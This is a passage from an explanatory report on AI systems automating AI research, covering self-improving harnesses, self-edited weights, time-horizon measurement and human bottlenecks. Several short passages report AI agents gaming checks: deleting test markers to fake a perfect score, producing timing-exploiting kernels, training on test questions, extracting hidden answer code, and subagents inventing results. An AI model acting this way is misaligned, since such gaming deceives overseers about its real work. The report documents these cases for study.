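With $k = 1.23$ and a saving of 1%, $s$ is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%.

Saving 1% of a frontier training run is still worth a lot of money, and the search took days where experts would have needed weeks. Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain is far larger than Gemini's, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

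At each release, Anthropic gives its new model a script that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the script run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world training gain, because the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting script is. A frontier company has already removed most of the easily fixed inefficiencies from its own training code. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people, since all of them start from the same script. Because speed-ups multiply, Mythos Preview's result is equivalent to between three and four threefold improvements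 in a row, compared with one for Opus 4, and shouldn't be read as seventeen times as good.

*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Recursive, 2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. Recursive tested it on problems where the easy gains had already been made. One was the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, just under 3%. On another benchmark, of 235 kernels, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated hardware limit.

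Recursive's system beat the best community solution to autoresearch, a task published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent has to train a small language model as well as it can in five minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip most AI training uses. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Karpathy's agent worked on the task overnight, and several dozen people with hundreds of agents then improved the result together. Their best solution scored 0.9372 after Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from it, while Recursive's scored 0.9109. The community's solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result.

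Karpathy's starting code already contained good design decisions, so Recursive also started its system from a deliberately naive version. The system improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have discovered the techniques independently, because the underlying models may have read about many of them, including the community's own. The run still shows that a search can turn a poor training program into a competitive one. That may be enough to speed up AI research, although recombining known techniques will presumably stop producing gains at some point.

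All of these searches pass on better code. Within a run, later changes build on earlier ones: AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to produce its program for finding faster matrix-multiplication methods. The gain lasts beyond the run if engineers adopt the code, and the next Gemini then takes slightly less time to train. The system doing the searching hardly changes. AlphaEvolve can revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, and Novikov and colleagues found that it works better with a stronger model, so a better Gemini would improve it. But a 1% saving in training time contributes very little to making Gemini better. Anthropic's test has no feedback, because every new model starts again from the original script.

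### Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent's harness is also a program, so the same search can work on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine was an early demonstration. Before each edit to its harness, the agent received a record of its failures on coding tasks. Typical changes were better tools for viewing and editing files, or a step that generated several solutions and chose among them. Zhang and colleagues reported that the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

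To test whether self-modification mattered, the team also ran a version in which the agent making the edits never changed. The full system outperformed it, which is some evidence that the agent had become better at making improvements, at least when the improvement was itself a coding task. The full system also outperformed a version without the archive. In a side experiment, the team tried to evolve an agent that didn't falsely report having run its tests, but one descendant got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the check relied on.

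Newer models have raised scores considerably. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, reports a November 2026 comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a related set of coding tasks. A system called ELITE raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%. ELITE was almost nine times faster because, during the search, it reads the code of several modified agents and merges the changes that look compatible, instead of running each candidate on the benchmark. This avoids much of the work of checking candidates, though the final result still had to be confirmed on the benchmark.

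Coding skill is only a rough stand-in for research skill. The company Weco therefore built AIDE², which improves a research agent and measures it on research tasks. In Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the search appears twice, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent $a$ works on a task $t$, such as training a model to predict something, and writes one solution after another:

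$$x_i = a\left(x_{<i},\, r_t^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the next solution, $x_{<i}$ stands for all earlier ones, and $r_t^{\text{pub}}$ is the score the agent can see. When its budget runs out, the agent submits one solution. The system marks it on hidden data, which gives the agent a hidden score $h_t(a)$ for that task. The agent's grade is the average of its hidden scores over all $T$ tasks:

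$$g(a) = \frac{h_1(a) + h_2(a) + \cdots + h_T(a)}{T}$$

The outer loop has the same form, except that the things it writes are agents and the score is the grade:

$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}\left(a_{<k},\, g(a_{<k})\right)$$

The hidden score is meant to stop an agent from winning by exploiting the visible one. It affected which rewrites were accepted, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible score. Every agent also had the same budget for each task, so a higher grade had to come from a better method, not a larger budget.

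AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, the last of them at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. For comparison, the research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The results, with standard errors, were as follows (higher is better):

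| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimisation) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (improving a weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
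| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly improved on its starting point, and weather modelling was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The comparison with the human-built agent is less impressive than it sounds, because the two are level on FML-Bench, and on ALE-Bench the human-built agent was a weak baseline that did no better than the stripped-down agent the search began with. In the later rounds, from step 47 to step 85, the grade kept rising, but only ALE-Bench showed a clear improvement among the four outside benchmarks. Changes on the other three were within the margin of error.

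An experienced engineer would recognise many of the changes. The starting agent always worked on its best solution, while the final one divides its effort among five broad strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on its current best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Some inherited code has no effect, such as a new rule that penalises suspiciously high scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs and found that this rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

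Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had selected for that. The team asked the agents to speed up kernels, timed each kernel in isolation and then ran it in a real training program. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2% faster on its own but crashed or lost over half of that gain in real training. The starting agent produced hacks in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The rate for Weco's human-built agent was 39%. Some of the fall may reflect better engineering, because the measure can't separate kernels that exploit the timing test from kernels that don't work well elsewhere. The final agent's prompts also remind the model that hidden data will decide the score. In one instance, the search found and repaired a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed.

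The harness improvements carry over to other models, though unevenly. On ALE-Bench, with the same budget, Gemini 3 Flash using the final harness outscored Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 using the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about as well with either harness.

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive self-improvement, but in the eight-day run Weco's human-built agent, using a stronger model, wrote all 99 proposed rewrites of the agent being improved. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next proposal edited, while the editor stayed the same. The team tested separately whether an improved agent would be a better editor, and called this the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge of three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent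 and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40. That difference would be important if it held up, but the team considers three runs each too few to tell, and more runs were too expensive.

### Changing the weights

A better harness leaves the model's own abilities as they were. To change those, developers usually have to train the model, and the model can supply some of the training material itself. In the simplest version, it attempts a set of problems many times, a verifier discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the model on the solutions that remain. STaR, a method from 2022, did this with worked reasoning. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one correct solution in $n$ independent attempts is

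$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts. The developer can therefore train it on correct solutions to problems it usually gets wrong. Repeating the process can bring harder problems within reach, because the trained model solves some problems often enough to learn from that the old model almost never solved. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, however, more attempts don't help. A verifier that checks only the final answer will also accept solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and training will reinforce that reasoning.

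The next round starts from the new weights, so the model generates better training examples. This makes the process more of a loop than a search for faster kernels is, but people still write the training procedure, choose the problems and supply the verifier.

PostTrainBench tests whether an agent could take over the procedure too. The agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on a single GPU. It can look for data online and use any training method. In April 2026 the top agents scored about half as much as the developers' own versions. The developers had far more computing power, but they needed a model that was good at many things, while the agent could aim at one benchmark. With this narrower goal, agents sometimes beat the developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, brought one of Google's small Gemma models to 89% on a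 test of using software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one.

An agent that did well on PostTrainBench would have shown an important skill for building its successor. But in the benchmark the agent improves a small model that will never do the next round of training, so the gains from one round don't improve the next.

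*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that edits its own weights directly, without any training. The team gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its marked answers to practice math problems, and tools for running code. The model could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or examine its internal states. The tools blocked the usual training calculations, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

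The model noticed that nearly all of its completed answers were correct, but that many never finished. Some had reached the right result and then repeated the same few sentences until they hit the length limit. In one session it compared its internal state on finished and unfinished answers and calculated the direction $u$ in which they differed. It then weakened that direction slightly in two of its weight matrices:

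$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\, u u^{\top} W$$

This edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Later sessions added an automatic test on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The best edit from those sessions changed one setting by the same amount in 48 layers, which made them forget earlier text faster, according to the model's own account. Accuracy rose to 63.8%, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from finishing more answers within the limit rather than from learning new mathematics.

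Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose without ever falling over eight consecutive sessions. The gains did not compound, because every session started from the original weights. The model withdrew or abandoned its edits in five sessions and submitted edits in the other three, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. Each submission replaced the one before. The sessions differed only in their random seed, and three such results would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance. Huxiu's summary misreads the results as eight rounds of compounding improvement.

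The claim that this ability emerges with size also rests on little data. The three smaller versions each had only one session on their own weights. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, the 4-billion version broke itself in its own tests and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. With the same answer length as the smaller models, the 27-billion version also withdrew its edit. It succeeded in later sessions with shorter answers, which left time for more tests, but Fan and colleagues report these later sessions only for this model. The transcripts do support a difference in approach: the smaller models added random noise to their weights and guessed again when a test failed, while the largest took measurements first and dropped edits that its tests didn't support.

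In a second experiment, the team planted a known fault by overwriting part of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise. The damaged copy solved nothing. The team then told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. The intact model found the damaged matrix by looking for abnormally large values and capped them, but it also capped large values in 19 healthy matrices. The copy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Applying only the change to the damaged matrix would have restored it to 55.0%.

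An edit of this kind stays in the weights and could pass to later versions, but nobody has shown one edit building on another. There is also no evidence that the editor improves, because the original model did the editing in every session. As a next step, Fan and colleagues suggest having an edited model edit itself, with a person approving each new version before anyone uses it.

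## Where AI researchers are strong and where they fail

On problems where a program can score every attempt, such as Anthropic's training script, AI systems now outperform skilled people. Much of AI research has no such score. AI systems are much worse at deciding which question deserves a month of work, whether a disappointing result means a bad idea or a bad experiment, and when to give up. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", meaning that a system can be superhuman at one task and poor at another that people find no harder.

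### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR introduced the best-known measure of what agents can do alone, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The idea is to express an agent's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

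$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. An agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster. It succeeds in about half of its attempts at them overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

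Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. But to locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimates of how long a person would need. It warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring.

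METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the new set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. It previously doubled every seven months.

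The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

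However, doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than half of the doublings between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 fell in the easier range, but the later growth did not.

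Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

Even an accurately measured time horizon overstates what an agent can do in a real job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times are more like new contractors than people who know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark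 horizon is estimated from other test scores rather than measured by METR, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. Still, one would expect a large gap given METR's own description of its tasks.

### Physics problems with a single right answer

Theoretical physics shows more clearly where AI researchers are strong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Most were variations on recent research, such as a published calculation redone in four dimensions instead of five. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. An agent could not look up or guess any of the answers.

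GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems, at an average cost of under $3. It seemed at first to have got several more wrong, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found that the mistakes were theirs. The one problem it failed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and just as many without access to the web. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. They ran each agent only once per setting, so differences of a few problems mean little.

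Chandra and colleagues also point out that a calculation comes late in research. Physicists first need a theory, a good question about it, and a way to turn that question into a calculation. If the problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this, and dwell on details that people find dull when asked to propose new problems. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions.

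### Open problems with a score

Agents can do very well at research where the method is open but the measure of success is fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

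People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, though, and the agents could tell at any moment whether they were getting closer, which nobody can do in most research. Anthropic also acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents manage without a score, using what it calls shadow evaluations. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

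They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One is about whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before the correct answers are known. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional GPU credit, and full use of a computer and the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

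The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The human researchers recognised the agents' opening hypotheses as close to their own early ideas.

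Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers without hesitation. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. The authors' main complaints were badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and prose so hedged that they struggled to tell what the agent had done. Originality was less of a problem, and the personality paper's 3 out of 4 for it was the highest mark either paper got on any single criterion.

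The logs show how this happened. The agent on the personality question planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches to the alarm, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining days arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could do better. Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this argument "proof by example".

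Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a person might have started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools, ignored instructions about page limits and exploration time, and spent less than half of their $3,000 budget.

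Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. The agents began with appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times a subagent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent caught it.

Two papers can't establish a failure rate. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would still fail both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. The conclusion is better supported by how far the papers fell short and by the recurrence of the same mistakes. When the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, it also ran underpowered experiments and reported a negative result. It did find real data to test its alarm on, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial examples. It also used its whole budget in just over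 two days.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Members of the core team say they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the reviews and the material from one of the two runs so that others can check them. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

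A bigger reservation is that several stronger models have appeared since, but METR's November report suggests that the weakness has persisted. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its staff do for a living, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

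### What passing peer review shows

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and described in Nature in March 2026. The system generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference, where the reviewers didn't know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts this as an early proof of concept.

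The system carried a project from idea to finished paper, and reviewers found the paper good enough for a workshop, which sets a lower bar than the main conference. The result doesn't show how often the system can do this, because producing papers is cheap and outsiders can't see how many a developer discarded before submitting. It also doesn't show that the findings were right, because reviewers have only a few hours per paper and don't check every detail. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by another.

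Another company, Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of a language-technology conference in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The same doubts about selection apply.

In a more recent test with less human help, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two other AI models reviewed each paper twice. One placed all five at workshop level, while the other was harsher and found none fit for a main conference. Both gave high marks for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and lower ones for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). AI reviewers are a weak substitute for experts, but their verdict resembles the physicists' comments on agents' taste in problems.

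### Choosing the next step

A whole paper combines hundreds of decisions, so a rejection is weak evidence about any one of them. Anthropic has tested single decisions, using 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when one of its researchers, investigating an open problem with Claude, took a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

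Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the figures don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. Even an adviser with no more insight than the researcher should win most comparisons against known mistakes, so Opus 4.5's 51% is rather poor. In the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins at that rate against strong moves, mistakes would have to make up more than two-thirds of a mixture of the two sets for it to win a majority.

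Another difficulty is that the judge had information about the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured suggestions from other Claude models. The second set of moments was meant to check for this. Crude favouritism looks unlikely, because it would have led the judge to prefer Claude's suggestions there too. Hindsight would still exaggerate the difference between the two sets, because it counts against the researcher in the first and for the researcher in the second.

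Comparing models with each other avoids much of this, because they were all tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 13-point rise is roughly 12 points, so this kind of judgment has probably improved, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Work that passes the test and still isn't good enough

Jaggedness also appears within ordinary engineering. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes. Maintainers want a change to fix the bug, but they also want it to fit the rest of the project and be understandable to the next programmer. So a 94% score on SWE-bench doesn't mean a company could use 94% of the code as it stands.

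AI systems also fail at more basic tasks. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of the debugging problems OpenAI has collected from its own research, including some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

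Anthropic's internal figures look much better. By May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. But "open-ended" means the engineer hadn't specified the problem clearly. Finding out why training jobs crash is open-ended in that sense, but everybody can tell when the crashes stop, whereas the questions in the shadow evaluations had no clear end point.

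### Why the abilities are uneven

The most common explanation is that AI systems do better where developers can train them on clear feedback, as in Salvaggio's point about answers that software can mark. It may take a year to learn whether choosing one research direction over another was right, and even then people may disagree, so developers can't easily train on such decisions. This explanation fits the physics results and the failed papers, but it fits OpenAI's debugging problems less well, because there is little room to disagree about whether a bug is fixed.

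An agent can also get feedback during a task without having learned how to use it. The agents in the shadow evaluations received accurate criticism and did little with it. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar result from a complex board game, in which several frontier models kept notes on what they had learned but played no better after 30 attempts.

Training data may also matter. Models learn from published papers, which describe the approach that worked but rarely the months spent on approaches that didn't. A model trained on nearly all of the physics literature may still have seen few examples of a researcher abandoning a project and starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that human data also leads agents to misjudge how much they can do in a given time. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it may stop far too early because it learned from people,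 who can't work that fast. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested directly.

The third candidate is the length of the task. Over several days an agent has to compress its record of earlier work to keep within the amount of text it can read, and instructions get lost. This probably explains the broken page limits, but not every failure. If failures were random slips that pile up over time, GPT-5, with six attempts at even odds, would have had the same result every time on only about 3% of tasks close to its horizon. It did so on about two-thirds, which suggests that particular tasks demand something the model lacks. Length also doesn't easily explain why the agent with the personality question made its worst decision only five hours into a six-day run.

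How long the weakness lasts depends partly on its main cause. If that is missing feedback, a program that could reliably tell good research from bad would let developers train for judgment much as they now train for coding. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected every draft from the agents' own review process. That is encouraging, but every draft deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

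## How the remaining human work limits the speed-up

Research work that AI systems can't do takes as long as before, however fast the systems become, so it makes up a larger share of the total time as the other work speeds up. Amdahl's law, which underlies one of CSET's four scenarios, gives the size of this effect.

### Amdahl's law applied to research

The calculation is the one that limited the gain from AlphaEvolve's faster Gemini kernel, applied to a whole research project. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, then

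$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 90 days of a 100-day project ten times faster, then $p = 0.9$ and $s = 10$. The 90 days shrink to 9, the 10 days of human work remain, and the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 times.

From there, the company could make its agents ten times faster again, or it could give them nine-tenths of the remaining human work. Either change would bring the overall speed-up to about 9.2 times. Making the agents faster leaves the maximum possible speed-up at 10 times, but giving them more of the work raises it to 100.

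The share of research work that AI does today is much lower. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI did 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision. With $p = 0.26$, even if AI did its share instantly, research would speed up by a factor of only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, if nothing else changed.

The limit of 1.35 applies only to what the lightly supervised 26% of the work can contribute by itself. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by more than that, by a factor of 1.7, probably because AI also helps with the other 74%, where people supervise it closely. If the 26% took no time at all, the rest would have to go only about 1.26 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. The required speed-up would be somewhat higher in practice, because part of AI progress comes from extra chips, which agents don't speed up.

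The formula also treats research as a fixed list of tasks done in order. One difference in real research is that companies add tasks when those tasks come to take less work. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting all four as time saved would exaggerate the gain, but the company did get fixes it would otherwise have gone without.

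Projects can also overlap. If each project needs a researcher's decisions on only one day in ten, the researcher could in principle direct ten projects at once while agents do the rest. Output would then rise tenfold even if the agents were no faster than people, although each project would take as long as before. This suits a company with many independent questions but is much less useful when every experiment depends on the result of the last one. Finally, a company can replace expensive work with cheaper work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of having an expert choose one.

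Another common mistake is to estimate $p$, which is a share of working time, from a statistic that measures something else. By May 2026, for example, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but $p$ was not 0.8, because writing code took up only part of the engineers' time.

### Code review and the moving bottleneck

If writing a piece of software takes four days and reviewing it takes one, review is a fifth of the work. If the writing becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.4 days, and review is 71% of it. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

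The company responded by having Claude check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. It found that checking every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, and its existing checks had missed all of those bugs. Claude would also have missed the other two-thirds, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers.

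AI writes most of Google's new code, but people are still involved in most code changes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, and that human developers review this code. Huxiu reports that only 11.9% of Google's pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) involved very little human interaction. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of code and the other a share of changes. Still, an AI-written change that an engineer spends an afternoon correcting counts in full towards the 75% and not at all towards the 11.9%.

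DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, calls the extra checking a "verification tax". DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes developers saving time on writing code and then spending much of it auditing what the AI wrote. Teams can reduce the time this takes by changing how they review code. Some teams at Google Cloud stopped commenting on style in disposable code and gave reviewers an AI-written summary of what each change might break. They also let colleagues in distant time zones approve a change on condition that it passed its tests, which removed delays of 12 hours. Much of the human time in that case was spent waiting, and cutting it didn't require better AI. But the number of bugs per line stayed the same, so faster development also meant more bugs.

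The same shift is visible in other sciences. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to check AI output. Anthropic also says it has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. As code becomes easier to write and experiments easier to run, people have more code to review and more experiments to choose between.

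Sources disagree about how much the remaining human work limits the overall speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved and there is no significant end-to-end acceleration. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements are compatible if AI sped up some steps a lot but the whole process only a little. The findings in a safety report also have to be judged against a threshold, unlike an executive's remarks in an interview.

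METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check this finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of code review, because a bottleneck can slow a company down without stopping it from speeding up further.

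### Which weaknesses matter for the loop

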